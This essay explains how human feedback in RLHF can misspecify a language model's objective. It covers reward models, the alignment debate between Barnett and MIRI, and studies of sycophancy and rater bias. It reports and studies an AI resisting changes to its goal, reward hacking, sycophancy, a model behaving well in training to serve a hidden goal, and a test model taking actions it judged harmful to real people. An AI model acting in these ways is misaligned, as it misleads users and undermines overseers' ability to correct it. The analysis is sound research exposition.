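# Misspecification through human feedback in the training of language models

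## How do written goals and human ratings each shape an AI system?

Misspecification is a mismatch between the objective people train an AI system on and what they want from it. It can arise in any system that learns by pursuing a measurable target, including robots and game-playing programs. The AI systems most people now use are language models, which produce text one small piece (a token) at a time and which companies offer as chat assistants. Developers shape much of an assistant's behaviour through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model to produce responses that score well by human ratings. The ratings stand in for what people want, and where the two differ, training pushes the model toward higher ratings.

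Worry about misspecified goals is older than chat assistants, and its best-known illustration doesn't involve human ratings. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, imagined a superintelligence (an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field) whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Well-meaning programmers could build such a machine by making a serious mistake when designing its goals. It would turn first the earth and later growing portions of space into paperclip factories, and it would resist any attempt to change its goal.

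The machine in the example harms people without malice, as a side effect, because they and their surroundings consist of matter that could become paperclips. Its objective is literal and omits nearly everything people care about, and it is capable enough to find means that its designers never considered. Bostrom added a subtler case, less often retold, in which the machine brings about a world that people today might judge desirable but that has irreversibly lost something essential to human flourishing. The mistake in that case lies in the human judgement of what is good, so it is somewhat closer to the problem with ratings.

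According to the Alignment Forum wiki entry *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky first raised the paperclip idea on a mailing list and has since said that he meant a failure in which designers supply one goal but the machine's internal processes settle on another that looks arbitrary to humans. Bostrom's version illustrates misspecification instead, because the mistake is in the goal itself.

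### From written objectives to learned ones

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts itself so that high rewards become more common. The reward is easy to define for the board game Go because the rules settle who has won, but most tasks have no such rule. In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, a talk on safety work at Google DeepMind, Dragan (2024) recalled the difficulty of writing an objective for a self-driving car. Someone has to define passenger comfort and decide when the car may cross a double line, which is technically illegal in California but sometimes what people want.

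Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, made the same point using the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward must be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and nobody knows how to define "clean table" in those terms. A designer can write a simpler formula that roughly matches the goal, but the robot may then score well on the formula without doing what anyone wanted. Researchers call this reward hacking.

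Their workaround uses human judgement, because people can often recognise good behaviour that they can't define or demonstrate. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one, usually within five seconds. One neural network fitted a reward function to these choices while another learned to maximise it. With about an hour of human feedback, the researchers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task with no obvious formula.

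People judged less than 1% of what the program did, and the learned reward function scored the rest. This saving in human labour makes RLHF practical, but it also means that a learned reward scores a great deal of behaviour that no person has looked at.

In their mostly critical survey, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) still credit the method with reducing reward hacking compared with hand-written proxies for the goal. They also note that the system learns what people approve of, which can differ from what is good. Replacing a written objective with a learned one shifts the weak point from the formula to the human raters and the network that imitates their judgments.

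### Training a chat model, step by step

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used it to build OpenAI's InstructGPT, as described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. OpenAI later trained ChatGPT using the same methods with small changes. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) treats the InstructGPT recipe as the canonical one.

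Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a vast amount of text, mostly from the web. The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In Lambert's example, the prompt was "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base model Llama 3.1 405B gave George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a deadline under a gambling law and some facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training of the kind described below, named Bush, gave the dates of his presidency and stopped.

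The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good responses to sample prompts and the model learns to imitate them, using the same next-token prediction as before. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts at this stage and hired about 40 contractors for the human work.

Imitation has limits, so in the third stage developers collect judgements. The model produces several responses to one prompt, and a rater (any person whose judgement of a response is used in training) says which is better. Developers ask for comparisons because people give them more consistently than marks out of ten. Ziegler and colleagues tried absolute scores first and found that people struggled to make fine distinctions consistently. The InstructGPT raters ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. Any two raters agreed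 on about 73% of comparisons.

From these choices developers fit a reward model, a network that predicts which responses raters prefer and can score new ones. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(y ≻ y′ | x) = σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) )

Here x is the prompt, and y and y′ are two responses to it. The left-hand side is the probability that a rater who sees x prefers y to y′. The term r(x, y) is the reward model's numerical score for y. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where e is the constant 2.718…, converts any number z into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. If y scores 1 point higher than y′, the probability is about 73%, and if it scores 3 points higher, about 95%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to every score would not change the probabilities. Christiano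 and colleagues compare the scheme to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

Fitting runs from the choices back to the scores. For each pair the developers know which response won. Calling the winner y, they adjust the network to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average:

−log σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) )

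The loss is about 0.05 when the winner already leads by 3 points, so the network barely changes, but it rises to about 3.05 when the winner trails by 3, which produces a large correction. Truth and usefulness affect the loss only through the rater's choice, so a rater who picks a fluent wrong answer over a clumsy right one moves the scores just as effectively as one who picks correctly.

Reward models also match human choices only loosely. Lambert and Calandra (2023), in *The Alignment Ceiling*, report that the models typically agree with at most 60–75% of human choices held back from their training. Some of that shortfall is probably unavoidable because raters often disagree with one another.

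In the last stage the reward model takes over from the raters. The model in training is now called the policy, because reinforcement learning treats it as a probability distribution over the responses it might give to a prompt. It writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Ouyang and colleagues ran this stage on about 31,000 prompts without any human labels. Their central objective was to choose the policy π that makes this quantity as large as possible:

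E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

The first term is the expected reward, where E denotes an average over prompts x from the training set and the responses y that π writes to them. The second term is a penalty for drifting from π₀, the model at the start of this stage. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) over the same prompts and responses, where π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to response y. It is zero when the two models behave identically, and it grows as the policy shifts towards responses that were improbable at the start. The developers choose β, a positive number that sets how strongly drift is penalized. A response that training has made ten times as likely contributes about 2.3β to the penalty, since the natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.3. Increasing β keeps the policy closer to its starting point and limits how far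 training can push it towards high scores.

Ziegler and colleagues gave two main reasons for penalizing the policy's distance from the starting model. The penalty keeps the text coherent, and it keeps the policy where the reward model's scores are reliable, since a reward model fitted to one kind of text can be badly wrong about another. But the penalty does not measure distance from what people want, so strengthening a flaw the starting model already had adds little to it.

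The method worked very well by the raters' own standard. They preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Some of the improvement went beyond pleasing the raters. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text, InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Human ratings carry a lot of information about quality, despite their faults.

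### Two places where intent enters

People's intent reaches a chat model by two routes. One is the user's instruction, which is part of x in the formulas above and arrives after training. The other is the training signal, the scores that developers use to make some responses more likely and others less likely. Those scores have already determined how the model tends to respond to every x. A user can write a flawless instruction and still receive an answer shaped by an error in the scores, because the instruction does not change the model's parameters.

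An accident at OpenAI shows the separate effects of written goals and human ratings. Ziegler and colleagues were training a model to continue passages of fiction in a positive tone, and they had told raters to give very low marks to sexually explicit text. A change to the code then reversed the sign of the reward, so training favoured whatever the raters liked least, while the pressure towards natural language remained. The model learned to write fluent, explicit continuations even when the opening passage was innocent. The team was asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after it had finished. The instructions to raters and the prompts were sound, and only the reward signal was wrong.

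Ouyang and colleagues knowingly trained InstructGPT on a different ordering of values from the one they wanted. The team had raters put helpfulness to the user first when they compared responses for training. For the final evaluations, it asked raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because these were what it really cared about. The team explained that training on that ordering would have required difficult design decisions, which it left for later. It also noted that the raters had not written the prompts and might misread what a user meant. Such a misreading becomes part of the signal that shapes answers to other users.

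Dragan says this division changed the worry. Around 2015, the fear was that a robot told to tidy a room would sweep away a carefully built house of cards because it had no way of knowing that anyone valued it. A present-day language model can say that the owner would mind, but developers do not set that knowledge as the target of optimisation, and Dragan sees no reliable way yet to do so.

The training signal has become harder to describe since InstructGPT because annotator feedback is now one of several sources. Annotator feedback consists of ratings from people paid to judge responses, usually under written guidelines. User feedback comes from features such as the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in a chat window. Developers also use AI judges, models that score other models' responses, often against written principles. Verifiable rewards come from automatic checks, such as a unit test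 on a piece of code. Lambert describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek finished training its R1 model on a blend of verifiable rewards for reasoning problems and preference-based reward models for general requests.

OpenAI published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) after an update made ChatGPT too eager to please. The article describes training on reward signals from various sources, which assess, among other things, whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. OpenAI has to decide how much each signal counts, and it calls the choice of signals a difficult question. So although developers gave up trying to write a formula for a good answer, they still write part of the objective by hand, through the guidelines that raters follow and the weights that determine whose approval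 matters most.

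## If a model understands what is asked, what can still be misspecified?

Understanding what people care about is only part of the problem of specifying goals. In older examples of misspecified goals, such as Bostrom's paperclip machine, things go wrong because the programmers left out nearly everything people care about. A language model seems not to have this defect, because it learns most of what people care about from text. It can say, for example, that the owner of a house of cards would mind losing it. Some people have concluded that the specification problem is largely solved and that any remaining danger lies elsewhere, but they are right only about what models can understand.

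### Wishes and genies

Much of the dispute goes back to a story in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007). A wheelchair user's elderly mother is inside a burning building. The wheelchair user owns an Outcome Pump, a mindless device that keeps resetting time until a chosen outcome occurs. The device doesn't take instructions in English, so its owner identifies the mother with a photograph and sets the device to favour futures in which she is further from the centre of the building. The gas main then explodes and throws her body into the air, quickly moving her away from the centre, as specified.

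Forbidding explosions doesn't help much, because the mother then falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. Each added condition rules out one bad outcome and leaves countless others possible. The owner wanted her alive, unhurt and preferably not terrified, and would have accepted the death of the family dog to save her but preferred to avoid it. None of this was in the wish. A human rescuer would consider it all without being told and would never think of blowing up the building, which is why the wish sounds safe to the person making it. Yudkowsky concluded that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." He allowed that a full description of one person's judgements would be finite, but not short.

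In a preface added to the essay in May 2024, Yudkowsky wrote that its subject is how much information human values contain, and therefore how much a designer has to get into an AI's goals. He said it was never about what an AI can't understand, and that the device in the story isn't an AI. Read as a story about understanding, it can look dated, because anyone can now type the wish in English and get a sensible plan back. Some readers don't accept Yudkowsky's account, since the device fails by missing what its owner meant.

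Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in his 2013 essay "The genie knows, but doesn't care" that an AI could understand a wish better than the person making it and still have no motive to grant it. He was answering the argument that an AI too stupid to understand the instruction "be friendly" is too stupid to be dangerous, and that an AI which does understand it only needs to be given the instruction. Bensinger replied that programmers give the system its goal early on, when neither they nor it fully understand human values, and that the intelligence it gains later serves that goal. It may work out that its makers would have wanted a different goal and still pursue the one it has.

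Bensinger also remarked that it is easy to set up a feedback loop with reality that rewards a machine for being smarter, but hard to set up one that rewards it for better answers to ethical questions. RLHF tries to do the latter by using raters' opinions as feedback, where a machine learning to predict the weather would use the actual weather.

### Barnett's argument and the replies

In October 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4 should have made people at MIRI more optimistic about alignment, the task of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. He accepted their distinction between an AI that understands human values and one that cares about them, but he thought it left out a third task that MIRI had also treated as difficult. He called this task value identification, which means producing an explicit function that people can consult to learn how good or bad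 an outcome is. Understanding alone doesn't provide such a function, because a system that understands values might lie about them or stay silent. In principle, an engineer could also install the function in another machine as its goal.

Barnett argued that GPT-4 comes close to being such a function. It answers ethical questions reasonably and generally does what a user means, even when the user's literal words mean something else. It can tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an average person, and it gives its judgments in text that anyone can inspect. He expected later models that also handle images to close most of the remaining gap, and he offered to bet on it.

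One objection is that average human judgement is too low a standard when the stakes are very high. Barnett answered that the burning building story requires no higher standard, because it is about the judgements the device's owner would make, and any ordinary person knows that the mother should come out alive. He also pointed to a 2017 talk by Nate Soares of MIRI, which used the scene in Disney's *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares had called this fairly realistic as fictional depictions of AI go, and had presented choosing the right objective and making a machine pursue it as two separate problems. Barnett reasoned that if both looked hard in 2017 and one has since become much easier, the whole task should look easier too. He still regarded getting an AI to care about the right function as unsolved.

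Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what a human will give a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. He distinguished getting something into an AI's predictive model from getting it into the AI's preferences, and said that MIRI's arguments had always concerned preferences. In his view, the complexity of human values matters because a designer has to transfer all of it by a method that nobody understands well, which is more dangerous than transferring a single bit of information. He compared better prediction to smoother ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine, which would be a real part of the machine if anyone could build it but were never the obstacle. He conceded that he had not expected GPT-4 and had not worded his older explanations with such a system in mind.

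Soares gave a somewhat different answer. He recalled telling people from an AI company in 2021 or 2022 that language models would find ethical questions no harder than other questions. He thought the hard part of specifying values was finding a concept of the good that stays good when a very capable system optimises strongly for it. A model could not supply such a concept by giving sensible answers to any number of everyday dilemmas, such as whom to call when a woman is in labour and the car has a flat tyre. He expected a bad future if a powerful optimiser pursued GPT-4's rough notion of morality. Even so, he considered specifying values the smaller part of the work, and attributed 80% or more of the total difficulty to aiming an AI at any chosen goal.

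In support, Soares recalled an old thought experiment of Yudkowsky's. An AI is unsure whether its objective is whatever people value or whatever they give a thumbs-up to. It can find out by making something that looks good to people but isn't, and seeing whether they rate it highly. The AI needs to understand people very well to build this test.

Barnett answered that he had never made the claim Yudkowsky was attacking, and that his original post already said MIRI had not doubted that an AI would understand human values. His point was about the legible function, and he thought Soares's flat tyre example understated what GPT-4 could do with moral nuance. He asked for a prediction of what people could do, in judging what is valuable, that models would still be unable to do in a few years. Soares replied that he didn't expect a model trained only on text from before 1990, if asked what superintelligent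 machines should do, to come up with the indirect schemes that researchers have since proposed, such as having a machine work out what humanity would want after much more reflection.

Part of the remaining dispute is about what "human values" means. The phrase can refer to what people say they value when asked, which GPT-4 describes well. It can also refer to what people would conclude after long and careful deliberation, including about situations nobody has yet imagined. Barnett replied that a machine built for a limited task, such as curing a disease without harming patients, may need only human values in the first sense.

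The two camps also disagree about how useful a legible judge of outcomes is. One sceptic said that a programmer could write code that phones a random stranger and asks what is good, and that nobody would call this progress on alignment. A defender of Barnett's side answered that a stranger is slow and lacks the context of the decision, whereas a language model can be part of the machine's own reasoning. That answer seems fair. A legible judge at ordinary human level is useful to some degree, and Bensinger acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted such language ability so early. But developers don't necessarily train on a good judge's verdicts, even when one is available. They can use a model's understanding to score responses, within limits, but the basic RLHF recipe takes its scores from raters.

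### Knowing, rewarding and acting

The 2023 exchange conflates three questions that apply to any model and request: whether the model knows what the person wants, whether the training signal rewards giving it to them, and whether the model acts on what it knows. Here, "know" can mean just that the model states the right answer when asked in neutral terms.

The training signal can reward the wrong behavior even when a model understands the request, because the model's knowledge comes mostly from pretraining, while its scores come from raters by way of the reward model. OpenAI's accident with the reversed sign is an extreme case, in which faulty code changed what earned a high score but left the model's knowledge of language and people intact.

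A model's knowledge of what is asked also doesn't determine how it acts, even when the training signal is sound. Training scores the model's responses, not the process that produced them, and only in the situations that came up in training. Bensinger's genie illustrates this problem, as does a concern raised on MIRI's side in 2023. A system with some unrelated goal might behave well in training because it expects good behaviour to serve that goal, and its scores would look the same as those of a system with the intended goal. This is an argument about future systems, not a measurement.

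However, a model's actions do not always match what it says. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a report for the UK AI Security Institute, found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 often took an action in simulated tests that it described, when asked directly, as harmful to real people. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people affected were not real. The finding does not show that human ratings caused the behaviour.

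Barnett and Yudkowsky disagree less than the tone of their exchange suggests, because they are addressing different questions. Barnett's evidence is about a model's knowledge and a tool that might improve the training signal, while Yudkowsky's reply is about a model's preferences, and so about how it will act. The signal itself got less attention, but one commentator argued that GPT-4's training on human feedback favours answers that appear sensible to people like those who rated it. For now, such answers mostly are sensible. Under much stronger optimisation, the old problem of the literal genie would return, this time through the training signal. Whether the result would be a catastrophe or a lasting nuisance is a separate question.

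Another part of the exchange shows why the training signal should be considered separately from the model's understanding. A defender of MIRI's position argued that reality corrects false beliefs but not bad preferences. Training on prediction corrects false beliefs about chemistry because they produce wrong predictions, but a system that cares about the wrong things can still predict chemistry perfectly well. A critic replied that developers decide what training penalises, so if half the training examples reward good conduct, training discourages bad conduct as strongly as it does false beliefs.

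The critic's point partly holds for RLHF. Human ratings discourage bad conduct, and InstructGPT behaved better as a result. But ratings discourage only the bad conduct that raters notice, and when a rater prefers a false answer, training rewards the model for giving it.

### The argument in steps

The case that ratings can misspecify the objective of a model that understands its users has four premises.

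1. A language model can understand a request, in the sense that it can say which response would serve the person who made it.
2. RLHF makes responses more or less likely according to scores derived from raters' judgements, whatever the model itself could say about the request.
3. Raters sometimes prefer the response that serves the person less well, and some of these mistakes lean predictably in one direction.
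4. Where mistakes lean predictably, responses with the features that mislead raters score higher than better responses without them, and training pushes the model towards those features.

Conclusion: a model can understand a request perfectly while its training pushes it towards a response that serves the person less well.

Barnett's evidence supports premise 1, so accepting his argument does not weaken the conclusion. Premise 2 describes the method. Premises 3 and 4 are empirical, and the argument's importance depends on how often raters err in a predictable way and how strongly those errors affect training. The conclusion is only that training pushes the model in a certain direction, which leaves open how far the model moves and how much harm follows.

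In an invented example, a user with no symptoms has just tested positive for a disease in a routine screening and asks a model how likely they are to have it. The user writes that the disease affects 1% of people their age, and that the test catches 90% of cases but wrongly flags 9% of healthy people. The request is clear, and the model understands it completely.

One response works through the numbers. Out of 1,000 such people, 10 have the disease and 9 of them test positive. Of the 990 healthy people, about 89 also test positive. So only 9 of the roughly 98 people who test positive are ill, a chance of about 9%. The response adds that a family history of the disease could raise the figure and that a follow-up test would narrow it down. The other response, two sentences long, says that the test catches 90% of cases, so the user has a 90% chance of having the disease and should see a doctor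 at once.

The rater has two minutes to compare the responses and no training in statistics. The short response is decisive, repeats a number from the question and matches most people's intuition. The long one gives a surprising figure and then qualifies it. The rater picks the short one, which is wrong, and the reward model learns from that preference.

Suppose seven out of ten raters in this position would choose the wrong answer. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, its score would then be higher than the right answer's by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points. Hiring 10,000 more raters and giving them the same two minutes would only make that estimate more precise. The user can't fix the score by clarifying the question either, because it was already clear.

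In the burning building example, the wish left out most of what the owner valued. Here, the user and the rater both want the true probability, so no values are missing or in conflict. The rater would probably have chosen the careful answer if given ten minutes to work it out on paper. The mistake is factual, so this problem would remain even if human values were very simple.

### Could a model learn the intended goal anyway?

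A critic can accept all four premises and still deny that their consequences are large. Training adjusts a network that already represents ideas such as honesty and helpfulness, rather than storing each verdict separately. The easiest adjustment that accounts for most of the ratings may be a general tendency to give people what they intend. The occasional rewarded falsehood would then be noise that doesn't change this tendency. InstructGPT offers modest support, since it made things up less often than GPT-3 even though its raters had put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness.

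A critic made a similar argument in 2023 in reply to MIRI's defenders. Training a system not to hurl coffee across the kitchen at someone who asked for a cup, the critic said, also moves it away from killing everyone when asked for a cancer cure. Both corrections belong to the same region of possible behaviour, so good ratings on ordinary cases could carry over to cases that no rater has seen. If so, this should also help with mistaken ratings, since the many correct ones would outweigh them.

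The essay *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* takes a related optimistic view, in which tendencies grow out of the particular actions that are rewarded. People become inclined to seek out ice cream because eating it activates the brain's reward circuits. According to the essay, the way to prevent bad tendencies in AI is therefore to avoid rewarding bad actions. The essay concedes that this isn't easy, especially since modern methods often use learned reward functions whose exact details their creators don't know. One reader asked whether the proposal was simply to use the true reward function. That question is hard to avoid with human ratings, because the hurried rater in the example doesn't know that the answer deserves a low mark.

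Whether the generalisation argument succeeds probably depends on what kind of mistakes raters make. If raters choose the worse response in 100 of 1,000 comparisons, a model that always favours the response that serves the user will agree with 900 of the ratings. If the 100 mistakes are random, a model that tries to anticipate the raters can do no better, because nothing in the prompt or the responses predicts them. The ratings then give no reason to prefer pleasing raters over serving users, and the critic's hope looks reasonable. But if the mistakes occur because raters reliably prefer short, confident answers to questions about probability, even when those answers are worse, a model that anticipates the raters can match all 1,000 ratings. Those 100 comparisons then consistently train the model away from the intended goal.

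Greater understanding doesn't clearly help in the second situation. Better information about the world makes it easier for a model to represent what users want, but also what raters will approve. One contributor to the 2023 exchange argued more generally that a better model of the world makes every goal easier to represent, so what matters is how easy the intended goal is to represent relative to its rivals. A trained network could also serve users well on most questions but favour the confident falsehood on the kinds of question where raters believe it, which seems more likely than following either rule on every question.

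Serving users and pleasing raters lead to the same responses wherever raters judge correctly, so good behaviour in everyday use can't show which of the two a model has learned to do. A better test would be to plant mistakes of a known kind and frequency in a set of ratings, train models on those ratings, and then ask the models questions with checkable answers. Suppose the planted mistakes favour confident wrong answers about medical tests. The critic's case would be stronger if the trained models still answered such questions correctly, and weaker if they repeated the mistakes, especially if they also made them on probability questions about insurance or criminal evidence.

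Researchers could repeat the experiment with larger models and longer training. The critic should expect larger models to absorb fewer of the planted mistakes, because they understand intent better. If they absorb more, they are using their understanding to predict raters' judgments. Researchers could also ask a trained model the same question in different ways. A model that answers 9% when someone asks for a bare calculation and 90% when a worried user asks for advice still has the knowledge, but training has taught it not to use that knowledge when giving the advice.

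## Where do human ratings depart from what people want?

Any large set of ratings contains mistakes. Many are random, such as misreading a line or clicking the wrong button, and do little harm because errors in opposite directions tend to cancel out. Systematic errors go predictably in one direction, so raters who face the same kind of comparison tend to make the same mistake.

Suppose each rater has a 60% chance of picking the better of two responses, independently of the others, and developers go with the majority. A single rater is wrong 40% of the time, a majority of 11 raters about 25%, and a majority of 101 about 2%. Now suppose the worse response has some feature that misleads people, so that each rater has a 60% chance of picking that one instead. The error rate then rises from 60% with a single rater to about 75% with 11 and about 98% with 101, so collecting more ratings makes the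 developers more confident in the wrong answer.

Reward models fit scores instead of counting majorities, but random clicking still weakens the preference they learn without reversing it. If 90% of attentive raters prefer the better response, the Bradley-Terry formula puts it about 2.2 points ahead. If a fifth of the raters then start clicking at random, its share of the votes falls to 82% and its lead to about 1.5 points. A systematic error can reverse the preference, as with the medical test question.

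### Time and expertise

Casper and colleagues' 2023 survey separated problems that better practice could fix from those that would need something other than RLHF. They put careless mistakes in the first group. Employers often pay raters per example, which gives them a reason to hurry, and some raters pass the work to a chatbot. Employers can at least pay for more time and check the results.

The survey puts hard tasks in the second group because raters can fail at them even with plenty of time. It cites a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues in which raters with no time limit missed over half of the critical errors in model-written summaries.

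*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) tested how well raters without expert knowledge can tell a good correction from a persuasive falsehood. The researchers collected 266 misconceptions, from easy ones (sound can travel through a vacuum) to hard ones (the sun is yellow when viewed from space). For each misconception, five crowd workers without internet access compared two replies to a user who believed it. One reply corrected the user and explained why, and the other agreed with the user. To make the second reply as convincing as they could, the researchers generated 4,096 versions and kept the one a reward model scored highest.

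The workers tended to prefer the reply that corrected the misconception, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging replies to somebody else, so the false reply wasn't flattering them. On the hard items, they probably couldn't tell which reply was right.

Expertise helps, but experts also make mistakes. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, each with an answer supplied by a specialist. The researchers at first marked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrong on several problems that it had solved. When they went back to the specialists, they found subtle errors in the original solutions, and Astra's answer matched the corrected one in each case. Its final score was 49 out of 50.

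A larger audit suggests that this is common. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists examined 308 apparent model errors on six physics benchmarks. They attributed 194 to wrong reference answers, ambiguous questions or missing assumptions in the benchmarks. Another 95 were correct answers that the grader had rejected, often because they were in a different but equivalent form. Only 19 were the model's mistakes.

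A wrong answer key used in training would penalise the right answer every time the question came up, so repetition would not average the error out. These benchmarks were used for testing, and answer keys differ from preference ratings, but Ansari and colleagues warn that optimising for scores on flawed benchmarks could reinforce incorrect behaviour and penalise correct reasoning. The errors in both studies were found because the questions had definite answers and somebody went back to check them. A rater comparing two essays or two pieces of advice has no definite answer to check against.

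### Agreement

The best-studied systematic error in human ratings is a preference for responses that agree with the user. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model learns from this preference to agree with or flatter people at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement.

To find out whether existing ratings encourage this, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of hh-rlhf, a public set of human comparisons that Anthropic had collected. They had GPT-4 compare the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, which was more concise, and which agreed better with the user's beliefs, biases and preferences. Then they fitted a formula that predicts the rater's choice from these features:

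P(A ≻ B) = σ( α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃ )

Each φ is +1 if response A has more of the feature, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal. Each α is the weight of that feature in raters' choices. Because the formula includes all the features, the weight on agreement measures what agreement adds when the responses are equally truthful, well written and so on. The formula predicted 71.3% of the choices that the team had held back, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

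No single feature changed a response's probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, from 50% to roughly 56%, which is a lead of about 0.24 points in a Bradley-Terry model. Agreement with the user was consistently among the strongest features, so its effect was probably close to that maximum. Truthfulness also helped a response win, all else being equal.

The effect is small in any one comparison, but it goes in the same direction across thousands of them. It is hard to interpret because the control for truthfulness is only as accurate as GPT-4's judgement of which response was more truthful. Agreeing with a user's preferences is also often right, as when a response follows a request for a vegetarian recipe.

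In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) addressed the second difficulty by asking whether the user's claim deserved agreement. They used a language model to label claims as valid, invalid, contested and so on, and to score how far each response endorsed them. The model's judgments of whether a response agreed inappropriately matched human labels about 92% of the time. The researchers applied the model to hh-rlhf, to votes from the public comparison site Chatbot Arena, and to Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators in five countries.

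The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the more agreeable response was preferred, minus the percentage in which the less agreeable one was preferred.

| Comparisons | hh-rlhf | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

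In all three datasets, the two responses were most often equally agreeable. When they weren't, raters preferred the more agreeable response about 59% of the time in hh-rlhf and Chatbot Arena and about 52% in Community Alignment. The hh-rlhf figure is not far from the earlier estimate, although it doesn't control for truthfulness or anything else.

Much of the preference for agreement is appropriate, because raters often favour agreement with true claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple explanation that raters teach models to flatter because they generally like agreement. However, Chatbot Arena voters favoured agreement most strongly on the invalid moral and interpersonal claims, where it is least welcome. A reward model might also learn from the valid claims to score agreement highly in general, even when the user is wrong.

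The differences between datasets suggest that the error depends on who the raters are and what they think they are being asked. Chatbot Arena voters compare answers to their own prompts, whereas hh-rlhf's crowd workers judged answers as if they had written the requests. People may also find it hard to notice when they are being flattered. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites research in which participants trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased.

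### Length, polish and confidence

A rater who can't check a claim may judge by how the response reads. Casper and colleagues noted that models trained with RLHF can sound confident when they are wrong, and that this can earn them better ratings. In some versions of the hh-rlhf analysis, an authoritative and assertive tone predicted raters' choices better than agreement with the user did. The ceiling of about 6 points also applied to good writing and to concision, the closest of the 23 features to length.

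These effects can add up. Under the formula, a response with two features worth 6 points each would have about a 62% chance of beating an otherwise equal response.

Raters are partly right to favor polish and length, since people do want clear writing, and a longer answer often contains more of what they asked for. Polish misleads raters when they rely on it instead of checking the answer. Whether raters favor longer or shorter answers can also vary with the task. The hurried rater with the medical test question chose the shorter answer because it was decisive, while another rater might take a long answer as a sign of care.

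### The rater's state

Someone who has spent the morning reading about violence may rate a comforting response differently from someone who has just started work. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that such changes could bias training. They write the rater's score for a response as r(x, y | s), where s is the rater's state at the time, including mood and attention. The reward model then learns from the average over all the states in which people gave ratings:

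p̄(y ≻ y′ | x) = E[ σ( r(x, y | s) − r(x, y′ | s) ) ]

In an invented example, one response soothes the user and the other tactfully corrects them. Rested raters pick the soothing response 40% of the time, and tired raters pick it 70% of the time. If half the ratings come from each group, the soothing response wins 55% of comparisons, and the reward model scores it higher even though rested raters prefer the correction.

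Collecting more ratings will largely average out the effect of raters' moods if those moods vary independently around a stable preference, but not if working conditions keep pushing raters the same way. The usual quality check, whether raters agree with one another, could miss this problem because tired people under the same conditions may agree.

This is still a hypothesis, with a plan for testing it. Most public evidence of strain among such workers comes from those who review harmful content. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that there is less direct evidence about people who compare responses, though the same workers may do both jobs.

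### Consequences that come later

Raters usually judge a response within minutes, but its effects may take months to appear. A rater can approve code after seeing it work, long before anyone exploits a security hole in it. Casper and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Perry and colleagues that found people miss security vulnerabilities introduced by AI coding assistants. Advice about money, health or a marriage can also take a long time to go wrong.

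This error is difficult to measure from ordinary preference data. Available datasets typically record the prompt, the responses and the rater's choice, but not what happened afterwards. Some of the consequences might appear in long conversations, but these are expensive to rate, so developers have a reason to include fewer of them.

### Raters who see only part of the work

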